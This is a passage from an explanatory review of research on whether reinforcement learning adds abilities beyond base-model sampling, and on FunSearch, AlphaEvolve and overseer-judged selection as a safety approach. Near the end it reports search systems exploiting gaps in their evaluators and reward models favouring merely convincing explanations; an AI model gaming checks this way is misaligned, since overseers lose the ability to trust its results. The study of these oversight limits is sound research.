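With RLPD, the strongest algorithm when unrestricted, restricting the hand to human-like movement lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points under MAQ and 7 under HiMAQ. Under HiMAQ, success fell from 100% to 62% on the hammering task but matched or slightly exceeded the unrestricted rate on the other three tasks. With IQL and SAC, the restriction raised the success rate, presumably because these algorithms had trouble finding any useful movement and the human recordings supplied some. HiMAQ with IQL matched the best unrestricted result and succeeded 87% of the time on the hammering task.

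The movements did look more human. In a test where 22 people watched pairs of video clips, they mistook the RLPD version of HiMAQ for the human 43% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers took the clips from the five best of 25 attempts, scored partly on human-likeness. The success rates are also rough, since each is based on only three training runs.

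Much of the performance loss also depended on how well the method described human movement. MAQ and HiMAQ learned from the same 25 recordings per task, yet HiMAQ recovered more than half of the performance MAQ had lost with RLPD. Developers who use a crude model of people to measure how much a human-like constraint reduces performance may therefore overestimate the loss.

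## Whether reinforcement learning solves problems that sampling cannot

OpenAI's o1-ioi and o3 were both trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing them couldn't show what a model trained only to imitate text could do with enough attempts. If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's existing solutions more likely, unconstrained optimization finds the same solutions with less compute, and a system that selects among human-like proposals could match it given enough attempts. If reinforcement learning adds new solutions, unconstrained optimization can solve some problems that selection can't.

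A base model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so researchers test what it can solve within a stated number of samples. Most of their experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer and gives it a reward of 1 or 0. In the usual algorithm, GRPO, the model answers the same problem several times, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

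If every answer in the group is wrong, every score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that problem. When a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight contains a right answer. Training is therefore least likely to get a signal from the problems where a new ability would matter most. It can still help with them indirectly, if practice on easier problems makes the model more likely to solve the hard ones.

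### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Both versions of each model received the same prompts, without worked examples, and usually made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

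The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved with 1 and 256 attempts at different points in its training.

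| Training steps | Training problems, 1 / 256 | New problems from the same source, 1 / 256 | MATH500, 1 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

The gains at one attempt are far larger than the losses at 256, and after 150 steps the trained model was still slightly ahead of the base model on MATH500. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms, and one of them, Reinforce++, finished about half a point above the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets. Their summary that base models consistently do better with many attempts is therefore a little too strong, but training clearly added very little coverage.

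The lists of solved problems support the same conclusion. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American competition for high school students, the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, but one of the 20 was a problem the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues suggest that Go differed from language because AlphaGo Zero could learn from random play, whereas random text almost never earns a reward. A language model therefore has to explore close to what it already writes. Training it to imitate a stronger reasoning model, by contrast, raised the share of problems it solved at least once, however many attempts it was given.

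### Lucky guesses and perfect selectors

Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024.

To check whether right answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base model's success, though the AIME sample is tiny. Programming problems provide a better check because a guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

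The measure also assumes a selector that always finds the right answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter base model and its reward-trained version on 120 AIME problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model produced a right answer to 30% of the problems, but selecting its most common answer gave the right one on only 17%. The trained model was right 19% of the time with a single attempt.

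With a perfect selector, the base model needed about four attempts to match one attempt from the trained model, and about 128 to match 64. With 256 attempts each, both models solved about 61% of the problems. So for a developer with a reliable automatic test, training reduced the number of attempts needed by at most a factor of about four. For a developer who had to rely on a vote, even 16 attempts from the base model were not enough to match the trained model. Reinforcement learning needs an answer checker only during training, while best-of-N needs a selector for every new question.

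Luck also distorts lists of problems that only one model solved. If two models each solve every problem with probability 1 in 1,000, and each makes 1,000 attempts, then about 23% of the problems appear solvable only by the first and another 23% only by the second. Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured a similar effect among five versions of one model that differed only in the random seed used for training. Picking the best version for each problem after seeing the results seemed to add 11.3 percentage points to the share of problems solved at least 10% of the time. Randomly shuffling the results among the versions reproduced 9.6 of those points, and no method of choosing a version in advance gave a detectable gain.

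### Longer and more varied training

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can solve problems that sampling cannot comes from ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA trained for unusually long on mathematics, programming, logic puzzles and other tasks. Its developers argued that such training extends what a model can solve. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this claim in *The Invisible Leash* with up to 16,384 attempts per question.

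On some puzzles, ProRL still solved more problems than its starting model at the largest number of attempts tested. These included a graph-colouring task, a task about moving boxes and a one-dimensional version of the ARC reasoning puzzles. On a different graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the problems with one attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and its starting model solved 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL solved 30% and its starting model solved 40%.

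Across about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics. It failed to solve 175 that the starting model solved. Luck must explain some questions in both groups, but luck alone is very unlikely to make the second group more than three times as large as the first.

A model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1 in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. The results on the 48 questions therefore show that training made the model much more likely to find some answers, but not that the starting model could never have found them.

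*h1* (2025) reports a clearer gain on chains of linked school mathematics problems. After training on gradually longer chains, the model did much better than the original model even when each had 128 attempts, including on chains longer than any in training. Training on single problems did not produce this gain.

When a task chains many problems together, a modest improvement on each problem can look like a new ability. If a model solves each problem 40% of the time, it completes a chain of eight about once in 1,500 attempts, so it has an 8% chance of completing the chain at least once in 128 attempts. If training raises the rate for each problem to 70%, at least one of 128 attempts almost always succeeds. The starting model could already do every step, and a selector that checked each step would have recovered much of the difference. But a developer who can check only finished answers still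 benefits from the training.

### When a crossover is statistically real

Curves that cross on a chart may cross only because of the problems in the test. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, asks what would count as proof. If the base model solves a problem with probability p per attempt and the trained model with probability q, the trained model's advantage with k attempts, averaged over all problems, is

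D(k) = average of [ (1 − p)^k − (1 − q)^k ].

A crossover requires D(k) to be positive at some k and negative at a larger k. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because the estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same answers.

Yang instead gives each problem a random weight, uses the same weight at every k, and repeats this thousands of times to see how far the whole curve could move by chance. This produces a band that contains the entire true curve with 95% probability. A crossover counts only if the band is entirely above zero at one k and entirely below zero at a larger one.

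The accompanying theorem shows that a one-sided test of whether the trained model ever falls behind has a false alarm rate no higher than the chosen level, such as 5%, in the limit of many problems, though this is not guaranteed for a finite number. The theorem assumes that the problems are independent draws from one population, that attempts are independent, that the largest k is fixed in advance, and that the advantage varies between problems at every k. It needs no assumption about how training changes success rates.

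Yang applied the method to nine published models with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and that support was narrow and disappeared after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models. All four fell behind on the chart after 25 to 74 attempts, but three of these crossovers lacked statistical support. Those three may still be real, because reliably detecting a crossover as small as ProRL's would take about 8,000 problems.

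Token limits can create or hide a crossover because an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Developers trained ProRL and a similar model, DeepScaleR, from the same starting model. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the starting model ran out of space in 31% of its answers, compared with 12% for DeepScaleR. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR stayed ahead of the starting model throughout at that limit. It fell behind at 16,000 tokens, but the crossover had statistical support only at 32,000.

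The cleanest test used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, with a 32,000-token limit and up to 128 attempts per problem. ProRL led its base model by 11.4 percentage points with one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 with 128. DeepScaleR led by 7.6 points with one attempt and trailed by 2.0 with 128. Both crossovers were statistically supported. Two larger, 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss, so this training doesn't always produce a crossover.

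### Problems that training makes unsolvable

A common explanation of the crossover is that training helps with easy problems and hurts hard ones. Yang proves that the curves would then cross at most once. The theorem assumes that a problem's success rate after training depends only on its rate before training, and that there is a single break-even rate between 0 and 1. Training can't move problems from one side of that rate to the other. Rates on one side must all rise or stay the same, and rates on the other must all fall or stay the same. There also can't be an extra group of problems whose rates drop to zero. Another theorem estimates when the curves cross, if the number of very hard problems and the effect of training on them both follow power laws.

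The data contradict the shared assumption that a problem's success rate before training determines its success rate afterward. The starting model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved the first 105 times and the second never. Yang also proves a minimum for the steepest slope of any single curve linking old and new success rates, assuming only that the slope is bounded. For ProRL, that minimum was more than twice the steepest slope of the fitted curve.

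This divergence matters more as the number of attempts (k) grows. Training raises the average success rate per attempt on the two problems from 11% to 41%, but with 128 attempts the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

About 3% of the competition problems were solved occasionally before training and never after it, and removing them made both crossovers disappear. On these problems, the trained models usually repeated one wrong answer. When Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine similar problems, it finished correctly only 17% of the time. Reinforcement learning can therefore add a new limit on which problems a model can solve, and drawing more samples does little to overcome it.

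In a controlled experiment, Yang trained one base model in several ways and allowed up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest of 3,000 new problems. Four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and finished 10 to 17 problems behind, though those final gaps could be due to chance. A version trained to imitate reference solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished 24 problems ahead. With one attempt, however, a GRPO version had gained 23 percentage points, compared with 12 for the imitation-trained version.

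### Must gains at one attempt cost success elsewhere?

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves conditions under which training has to make some problems harder. In the model behind the proofs, a language model has a fixed set of strategies and uses strategy j with probability w_j. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, so the chance of solving the problem is

p_x = Σ w_j q_xj.

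Training multiplies each strategy's weight w_j by e^(τ f_j), where f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems and τ is the amount of training, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This is exact for an idealized form of reinforcement learning, and GRPO only approximates it.

Suppose one strategy solves each of nine problems half the time, and another solves only a tenth problem, also half the time. The base model uses them 90% and 10% of the time, so its average success rate across the ten problems is 41% with one attempt at each. If training cuts the second strategy's share to 0.1%, that average rises to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the average falls from 99.9% to about 90%, because the trained model rarely solves the tenth problem.

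The first main theorem assumes exclusive specialization, meaning that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any change in the mix of strategies takes probability from at least one of them, so the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that only that strategy can solve. More generally, it is impossible to raise the success rate on one problem without lowering it on another if and only if there are positive weights y_x for the problems that make Σ y_x q_xj the same for every strategy. The weighted total of success rates is then the same for every mix, so one rate can rise only if another falls.

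Even when each strategy is the best at something, a model can sometimes change how it divides its attempts among them and do better on some problems without doing worse on any. In one of Liu's examples, a model that divides its attempts 60 to 40 between two specialist strategies solves three problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. If it switches entirely to a third, generalist strategy, it solves them 96%, 96% and 100% of the time.

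A loss on some problem isn't enough to make the pass@k curves cross, so Liu also assumes that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the base model's. Training of the assumed kind then lowers the probability of all those strategies, and the base model must have the higher pass@k at some large enough k. If a more successful strategy can also solve the hardest problems, there may be no crossover. A related theorem shows that, under exclusive specialization, requiring that no problem become harder than it was for the base model removes the crossover but also the whole gain at one attempt.

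Liu concludes in the abstract that reinforcement learning cannot widen the reasoning frontier, but this largely follows from the model's assumption that training can only change how often it uses each of a fixed set of strategies. The model also uses the same mix of strategies on every problem. A real network can learn to recognize which strategy a problem needs, and in the example above it could then improve on all ten problems at once. Liu proves that if each problem had its own separate mix and training were exact, no problem would get harder. Real models presumably fall between one shared mix and fully separate mixes, which fits Yang's finding that performance improved on most problems and collapsed on a few.

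### Drawing better answers from the same base model

If training mostly favours solutions that the base model already produces, a better way of sampling might find them without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples complete answers in proportion to p(y)^α, where p(y) is the base model's probability for answer y and α is usually 4. Lowering the temperature applies a similar power to one word at a time, which can lead the model into a common opening that has no good continuation.

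Suppose a model starts with opening A 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. It starts with opening B 60% of the time, then chooses equally among three continuations. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probability of each opening, so it favours B by 0.36 to 0.16. Power sampling squares the probability of each complete answer and adds up the results for each opening, so it favours A by 0.16 to 0.12.

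Computing these totals for every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps either the new version or the old one, based on the probability the model assigns to each. The selector therefore uses only the model's own probabilities, with no tests or reward model.

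| 7-billion-parameter mathematics model | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, which was not part of the reinforcement training. But sampling at a low temperature alone produced most of the gain. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as much text, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made power sampling up to 12.6 times faster by concentrating on the points where the model is uncertain.

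Power sampling is weaker on harder problems. On recent AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues found that it brought no consistent gain over simply taking the most likely word each time, while reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that power sampling beats low-temperature sampling only when the base model already suits the task. Like a vote, power sampling favours answers that are typical for the model, and the right answer to a hard problem is often not among them.

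Zhang and colleagues then looked for the word choices that produce the gain from training. They let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the text and recovered 90% of that gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% alone. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut its accuracy by more than half.

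With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with about 61% for either model alone, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Most of the substitutions were ordinary wording changes. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training changed its choices most, but not to which word to choose there. A selector that works step by step would therefore need to recognize the right word at a small number of points.

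### How human-like is a base model?

These experiments use samples from base models as a stand-in for human-like proposals, but the match is rough. A base model learns from millions of authors and can mix their knowledge and habits within one answer, so a sample need not resemble any particular person's work. Recent training text also includes a growing amount of AI output, some of it from models trained with reinforcement learning, so a base model may already have learned strategies that reinforcement learning discovered.

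Yue and colleagues give an example in which a Qwen2.5 base model's reasoning looks much like a reward-trained model's. The base model was asked how many residents of a town own four items. It got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second approach also failed, and its third gave the right answer, 73. People work this way, but they seldom publish their false starts, and the response alone isn't enough to tell whether the model learned the habit from people or from other AI systems.

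ProRL and DeepScaleR started from a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, which had itself learned through reinforcement learning. When that starting model catches up with ProRL, the result shows how little further reinforcement learning added to its coverage, but it doesn't show how far human-like proposals can go. The mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues and Yang's controlled comparison are better evidence on that question because they started from base models. Even with a base model, an overseer who relies on human-likeness for safety would need to know how much of the training text people wrote.

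## FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and repeated rounds of selection

Best-of-N draws all its candidates from the same starting point, while Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work in rounds. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the model bases its next proposals on the best versions. GenCorrect did something similar with contest programs, but only for five rounds. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve have found previously unknown mathematical constructions, so they pass the highest of the three bars for being better than human, at least on those problems.

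### FunSearch and the cap set problem

The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in which no three lie on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, and three different points lie on a line if their numbers in every position add up to a multiple of 3. With n = 2 there are nine points, and the largest such set has four. The number of points grows to 6,561 when n = 8, and mathematicians know the exact size of the largest set only up to n = 6.

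In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) wrote most of the program themselves. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that assigns the priorities, starting from one that gives every point the same priority.

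In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of this function, favouring high scores and short code. It labels the worse one version 0 and the better one version 1, shows them in that order, and prompts the model to write version 2. The evaluator runs the new function, measures the set it builds, and stores the function if it works. To avoid settling too early on one idea, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs. Every four hours it clears the half of the populations whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of the best program from one of the surviving populations.

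FunSearch found a cap set (a set of points with no three on a line) of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. The researchers used about a million samples from Codey, a fast code-writing model. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large.

FunSearch also raised the lower bound on the growth rate of the largest sets as n increases, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The known upper bound is 2.756. The researchers then read the winning function and noticed a symmetry in how it treated the coordinates. When they restricted the search to sets with this symmetry, the lower bound rose to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total improvement came after they noticed the symmetry.

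### AlphaEvolve's matrix method and scheduling rule

AlphaEvolve can change whole files of hundreds of lines, while FunSearch changed one short function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve used much stronger models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro, and gave them more background and feedback, so better proposals again greatly reduced the number of samples needed.

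AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 grids of numbers, called matrices. The textbook method takes 64 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found one with fewer that worked for ordinary numbers and could also serve as a building block for larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and uses complex numbers. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, rather than writing the method directly. The 15 successive changes it made to the program included switching to another standard optimizer, adding random noise, and penalizing values that were not close to whole or half numbers.

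The engineering example is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while its processors are still free, the spare processing capacity goes to waste. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine a score of

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ. A machine on which the job would take half of both resources scores −3, while one on which it would take half of the processing capacity and a tenth of the memory scores −5.8. The rule therefore avoids using up one resource while leaving the other idle.

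In use, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. Google chose it over a deep reinforcement learning approach because it performed better and because engineers could read, predict and debug it. An engineer could easily have written the rule, though apparently none had.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve without repeated rounds of selection, by giving the model the same starting program every time. The results were significantly worse on both tasks they tried.

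### Ten standard deviations from 400 samples

If the quality of the hospital model's plans follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Suppose the manager then asks for 100 variations on that plan, which are on average as good as the plan itself and have the same spread in quality as before. The best of these is another 2.5 standard deviations better. Four such rounds gain about ten standard deviations from a total of 400 samples.

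A single round would need about 10²³ samples to find a plan that good, and choosing the best of 400 in one round gains only 3.0 standard deviations. Each new round starts from the improved plan, so it needs no more samples than the first round to gain the same amount.

Repetition also makes the work manageable for a human overseer. Reading 400 plans at five minutes each takes about 33 hours, whereas reading FunSearch's million samples at that pace would take about 40 working years.

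But repeated selection makes the safety guarantee much weaker. Choosing the best of 400 proposals in one round makes any plan at most 400 times as likely as it would be without selection. Four rounds of 100 can make a particular sequence of four changes up to 100⁴, or 100 million, times as likely.

The assumptions cannot hold for long. Suppose patients wait an hour, and the average plan cuts the wait by 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A plan ten standard deviations better than average would have to cut the wait by 70 minutes, which is impossible.

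Repeated rounds of selection can fail if the variations become too similar. If the spread halves with each round, four rounds gain 4.7 standard deviations, which is still as good as the best of roughly 400,000 samples in a single round, but more rounds cannot take the total past about 5.0. Repeated rounds can also fail because most changes to a good plan make it worse. If the average variation is two standard deviations worse than the plan it came from, each round of 100 variations gains only about half a standard deviation.

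### How real searches stall

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each, from four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The final program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming problems. Most runs made a few large gains and then little progress. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had earlier deleted from an ancestor of the same program.

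Much of the later progress also came from adjusting numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only these settings, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the full run's best score.

Loss of variety seems to be part of the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Runs using only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a cheaper model, whose ideas were generally worse but different from those of the stronger models.

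Repeated rounds of selection don't always beat independent sampling. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system like AlphaEvolve, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Choosing the best of many independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. Showing the model a random selection of earlier programs that worked, without favouring the best, matched or beat it on six. But they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and all three methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the problem of fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had fitted 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, while the simple methods fitted 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402.

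Independent sampling may do well here because a single sample can involve a lot of search. Georgiev and colleagues explain that a program the model writes once can try millions of constructions.

On other tasks, the first drafts are nearly useless and repeated rounds matter much more. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that designs what a learning program observes and what it is rewarded for. On two navigation tasks, the best designs from repeated search led to success rates of 97% and 76%, while 30 independent designs averaged 2.1% and 0.8%. Even the best of the 30 fell far short, which is a fairer comparison than the average.

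People still make some of the most valuable changes. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With this change, all three of their methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

### Successors in 2026

Some successors cost little to run. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports breaking ten records for fitting circles into a shape, at a total cost of $28. Its system is a single script that keeps only the best program so far and asks the model for one change at a time. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used a search modelled on AlphaEvolve to find grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. AlphaEvolve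 is now on general sale through Google's cloud service, according to Tamulevičius, a Google engineer.

A stronger successor, TTT-Discover, also trains the model during the search. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran it with the open model gpt-oss-120b in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. In each of 50 rounds on a problem, the model makes 512 attempts and learns from their scores. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500 per problem. The system chooses which earlier solutions to build on with a formula much like AlphaGo's, but it uses the best result that followed from a solution instead of the average.

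Because only the best solution matters, the training also favours the top attempts. It raises

log( average of e^(βR) ),

where R is an attempt's score and β sets how much the best attempts dominate. With β = 10, an attempt that scores 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one that scores 0.5.

| Task | Best human | Earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
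| Program for an A100 graphics processor (microseconds) | 4,531 | none given | 2,198 |
| Program for an H100 graphics processor (microseconds) | 1,371 | none given | 1,161 |
| AtCoder optimization contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | none given | 0.71 |

The contest result beats the best human score by only about 0.01%, but the A100 program runs twice as fast as the best human-written one. On the overlap problem, AlphaEvolve improved on the human record by 0.000003, and TTT-Discover then improved on AlphaEvolve's result by sixteen times that amount.

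TTT-Discover is poor evidence of what selection among human-like proposals can achieve, though. It started with a reasoning model already trained on rewards, then trained it further on the problem's own score. A penalty limited how far the model could move from its starting point, but the evaluator's scores still influenced what it later proposed.

### Ordinary edits, unfamiliar results

FunSearch is the better test because its model, Codey, had learned from a large collection of code and didn't change during the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that Codey's programs share traits with human code, and that its suggestions only "marginally improve" on earlier versions. Another code model gave similar results, so the discoveries didn't depend on one unusually capable model. A system close to a pure imitator therefore beat the best human result on a well-known problem, with the help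 of a perfect evaluator and a program structure that people had designed. AlphaEvolve is a less clear case because it uses Gemini, and developers also train general assistants like Gemini on rewards.

The individual edits look ordinary in the newer systems too. Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types, including bug fixes, cleanup and efficiency improvements, all of which programmers make every day. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings. Edits that brought in an outside software library were rare but the most likely to raise the score.

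Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics". People had missed these because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so much time. The team thought AlphaEvolve was probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. This supports the case for ordinary ideas, since much of what people have missed on research problems, too, is a combination of things they already know.

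Someone could approve every edit to a program as something a colleague might try and still be unable to explain why the finished program works. Georgiev and colleagues find that when AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for a construction, people can study the construction but cannot easily interpret the program.

### Bootstrapping and training on selected outputs

Christiano's later version of bootstrapping is called Iterated Distillation and Amplification. A human overseer works with several copies of the current AI, which work on parts of a question, so the team answers better than the human could alone. Developers then train a new AI to give the team's answers directly, and copies of the new AI help the overseer in the next round.

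FunSearch improves only the proposals, while its evaluator stays the same. In Christiano's version, the judge is supposed to improve too, because the overseer has more capable assistants each round. In the hospital, these assistants might check a plan's staffing figures or look for wards where a similar plan had failed.

One of the simpler forms of bootstrapping in the discussion under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* is to train a student model on selected outputs. If the student learns to reproduce exactly what best-of-100 returns, the best of 100 answers from the student is equivalent to the best of 10,000 from the original model. After four such rounds, the result is equivalent to the best of 100 million, a gain of 5.7 standard deviations. This is well short of ten standard deviations because the student only copies the winners, which have a narrow spread. To do better, it has to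 generalize from the winners to answers that the original model would almost never have given, and then nothing limits how much more likely a harmful answer can become.

Another commenter suggested training a model on its own outputs, so that the standard of work it treats as good rises over time. A user would keep asking for the research of a "pretty good biologist", and the model's answers would gradually improve. Jermyn agreed that this was at least better than asking directly for superhuman research, but he thought a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a very dangerous misaligned model.

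### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that Christiano's methods would ever produce very powerful systems. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he also points out that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so overseeing a useful amount of AI work would take billions or trillions of judgements. Only a learned copy of the overseer could make that many, and the copy cannot judge a plan built on concepts the overseer doesn't have, as in the nanotechnology example.

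Repeated rounds make this objection more serious. A plan in the fiftieth round may depend on ideas from the tenth and the thirtieth, so an overseer who did not understand one of those ideas may be unable to judge anything built on it.

One commenter replies that the AI must have built its new concept from older ones, which are probably closer to what the overseer understands. Developers could reward the AI for explanations that let the overseer rerun the experiments, and the overseer could reject any plan that lacks such an explanation. FunSearch offers some support, because the researchers understood the symmetry it found well enough to use it themselves. But such a reward also favours explanations that are merely convincing, as WebGPT's reward model favoured convincing quotes.

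People can also check some results without understanding them. Anyone with a computer can confirm that the method with 48 multiplications gives the right answer, even without knowing why it works. This is probably the best reply, but it applies only to tasks where such a check exists.

Byrnes suggests a different role for approval, in which an imagined overseer might judge how an AI behaves, such as whether it is trying to deceive anyone, without judging its technical ideas. Similarly, a physicist may take pride in being honest because of someone they admire who knows nothing about string theory. Byrnes says he has no plan for building such a system.

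The commenters also disagree about which fields are hard to check. One commenter wonders whether the most gifted people choose mathematics over philosophy and long-term strategy because their work is easier to judge there. Another replies that strategy is testable, since goals are either achieved or not. Strategy can be tested this way, but a result that takes ten years to arrive cannot guide the next round of proposals.

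### When there is no automatic evaluator

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast and shows how much better one attempt is than another, and when people can isolate the part of the program that needs improving. AlphaEvolve can handle slower evaluations and larger programs, but Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

Building the evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, however, usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem.

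A repeated search also exploits any gaps in its evaluator. If the evaluator checks that a function is positive only at certain points, the search may return one that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit flaws of this kind. Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem when they rescored contest programs on hidden tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606.

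Google used several checks to reduce this risk for its scheduling rule. The evaluator was a simulator built from records of past workloads. Engineers then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured its effect again after deploying it in the data centres.

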